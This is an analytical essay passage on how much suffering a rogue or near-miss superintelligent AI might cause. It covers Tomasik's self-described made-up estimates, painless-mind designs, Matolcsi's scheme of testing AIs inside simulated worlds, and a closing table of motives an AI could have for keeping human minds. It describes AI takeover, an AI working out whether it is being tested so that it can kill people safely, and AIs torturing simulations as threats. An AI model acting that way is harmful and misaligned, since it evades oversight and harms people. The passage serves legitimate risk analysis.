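The near-miss argument implies that AI alignment research could make near misses more likely. Without any such research, AIs would have goals unrelated to people, so near misses would be very unlikely, and perfect research would make them impossible. The risk must therefore be highest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether more research would now raise or lower it.

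Tomasik also gives a deliberately simple calculation, which assumes that the future will contain a millionth of the suffering physically possible. An AI that successfully opposed suffering could remove at most that millionth, whereas one with a reversed goal would create nearly all possible suffering. Giving an AI concern for suffering would then make things worse on average if the chance of a reversal were greater than one in a million. He doesn't conclude that such concern is harmful overall, partly because people who care about suffering are also the most likely to work on preventing these errors.

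He also doubts that near misses would cause more suffering in total than other AIs. An AI with roughly human values might at least not let people be tortured or eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximizer would run any simulation it found useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that it created few conscious minds. The argument about near misses is more convincing on who would suffer, because an AI with a distorted interest in people may want to make as many as it can, while an AI with no interest in them will mostly hurt the humans it needs for some practical purpose.

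### Tomasik's estimates

Tomasik has tried to compare the suffering that a typical rogue AI would cause with the suffering in a future shaped by human values. He calls his numbers "made-up", gives them in arbitrary units, and says the analysis has huge error bars. Higher numbers in this table mean more suffering.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | AI inspired by human values |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers, virtual scientists and parts of the AI's own mind | 20 | 30 |
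| Experiments and other research | 80 | 60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would consider crazy | 10, with a question mark | Not listed |
| Wild animals that environmentalists insist on preserving | Not listed | 0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | Not listed | 3 |
| Simulations people value for their own sake, such as violent games | Not listed | 100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | Not listed | 15 |
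| Unknown physics that makes it possible to enlarge the universe or extend its life | 100 | 70 |
| Undiscovered ways to reduce suffering | Not listed | −50 |
| **Total** | **210** | **228.2** |

Tomasik doesn't add up the columns, and the difference between the totals means very little. If experiments by a rogue AI caused 100 units of suffering instead of 80, its total would rise to 230 and the order would reverse.

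Unknown physics accounts for nearly half of the rogue AI's total. Without that row, the rogue AI's total is 110 and the other total is 158.2. If the rogue AI wanted to minimize something, such as cancer, it might prefer a smaller universe. For that case, Tomasik suggests replacing the row's 100 units of suffering with 50 units prevented, which would bring the rogue AI's total to 60.

Tomasik's individual reasons are more useful than the totals. He expects experiments to cause less suffering in a future with human values because people have some empathy, as their efforts to reduce pain in laboratory animals show. But people are also more likely than a random AI to create conscious characters for entertainment. Satisfying human values also takes constant computation, whereas a finished paperclip can sit unchanged for a long time.

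The estimates cover far more than preserved humans. Most of the workers in the first row would probably be new kinds of minds, and the 80 units for experiments include explorations of minds unlike any on Earth. The suffering of human scans and emulations would be an unknown and possibly very small part of the rogue AI's total.

### Whether the AI could do without pain

An AI might get the same results from minds that never suffer. David Pearce, a philosopher whom Sotala and Gloor cite, proposes minds motivated by "gradients of bliss". Such a mind would always feel good, but slightly less so when something went wrong, and that difference would be enough to guide its behaviour. According to Arbital, even if the most efficient parts of an AI turned out to be conscious, they might have no machinery for pleasure and pain, which isn't obviously part of the most efficient design.

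Sotala and Gloor describe the possibility that an AI wanting obedient workers could give them fear without joy. On one psychological theory, fear and disgust trigger specific responses to danger, whereas joy encourages play, which helps individuals build skills and friendships over time, and the AI might have no use for workers' independent skills and friendships. Tomasik adds that a robot whose physical pain had been switched off might still feel a kind of anguish when it failed at its task.

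The AI could eventually stop needing conscious workers. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Tomasik quotes, compares a superintelligence to an experienced driver on a familiar road, who hardly has to think. People seem to need conscious attention mainly for new tasks, and few tasks would be new to a superintelligence. Tomasik expects that once an AI had designed its paperclip factories, simple machines could run most of them. The AI is less likely to stop needing conscious workers if its goal requires complicated minds.

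These replies are most persuasive about work, because an AI only needs the worker to finish the job and can change anything else about the worker. They are much weaker about experiments on humans, because a person who felt only gradients of bliss wouldn't react to an invasion as real people do, and the AI would learn less from studying that person. It would spare its human subjects pain only where the pain didn't affect the result and was easy to remove.

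Painless designs don't help with threats either. If the target can tell that the victims feel nothing, it has no reason to give in.

### The people inside a test

A plan to save people could also cause suffering. Matolcsi's successful civilization tests AIs in simulated worlds that have to seem real, so the people in them would experience what looks like a takeover. In some runs, the AI would start killing them before anyone stopped it.

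Matolcsi therefore proposes a rule that everyone in these simulations must end up glad to have been created. He would prefer to fill the roles with unconscious imitations of people or with volunteers from outside. If the AI would notice the substitution, he would allow conscious inhabitants but give them an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered badly would be grateful to have been created. He prefers imitations and volunteers partly because not everyone believes that a later good can make up for every harm.

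The rule also protects the AI. If the civilization simulated only unconscious AIs, a conscious one would know that it was in the real world and could safely kill people. The tests must therefore include AIs that may be conscious, and Matolcsi wants even those that fail to be satisfied with having existed. He accepts that a real AI doomed to permanent misery could still work out that it was not being tested, because his civilization would refuse to create such an AI.

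The civilization could also protect the inhabitants by running fewer tests with larger rewards, although Matolcsi favours many tests in case the AI reasons less carefully. A million simulations of today's Earth would put eight quadrillion people through a takeover, compared with eight billion in a single simulation. If the inhabitants were conscious, the extra influence on careless AIs would have to justify subjecting so many more of them to it.

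### How each motive would affect the people kept

An AI could have several motives at once and use copies of the same scan for all of them. One copy of a person might stay in storage while another lived happily with a compassionate buyer and a third was in an experiment. The table therefore shows the likely treatment of each copy, and other copies of the same person may be treated differently.

| Why the AI keeps or runs minds | Likely treatment | What could change it |
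|---|---|---|
| Information that might be useful later | No experience, in storage | A question that only running minds can answer |
| Experiments on people or societies | Suffering in some runs, then deletion | A statistical model that can replace the people |
| Predicting a particular person | No experience if a simple model is enough; otherwise short lives, some of them frightening | Better predictive models |
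| Sale to a compassionate buyer | No experience until the sale, then a tolerable life or better | No buyer appears |
| Sale to a curious buyer | No experience until the sale, then anything from a tolerable life to suffering | The kind of research the buyer does |
| Proof for a neighbour that it treats weaker parties well | Tolerable life | A convincing fake |
| A reward for leaving people free | Tolerable life | Doubt that anyone will pay |
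| A reward for any running human mind | Neglect, with suffering in flawed copies | A large enough penalty for each mind that suffers |
| A rule against killing | Neglect | Some concern for how people live |
| A wish for existing people to get what they want | Tolerable life or better | A distorted idea of what they want |
| A wish for approval | Alteration or replacement, probably by contented minds | A refusal to alter people |
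| A preference that only suffering people can satisfy | Suffering | A substitute that the AI accepts |
| Threats against someone who cares about people | No experience unless the AI carries out the threat, then suffering | A target that is known to refuse |
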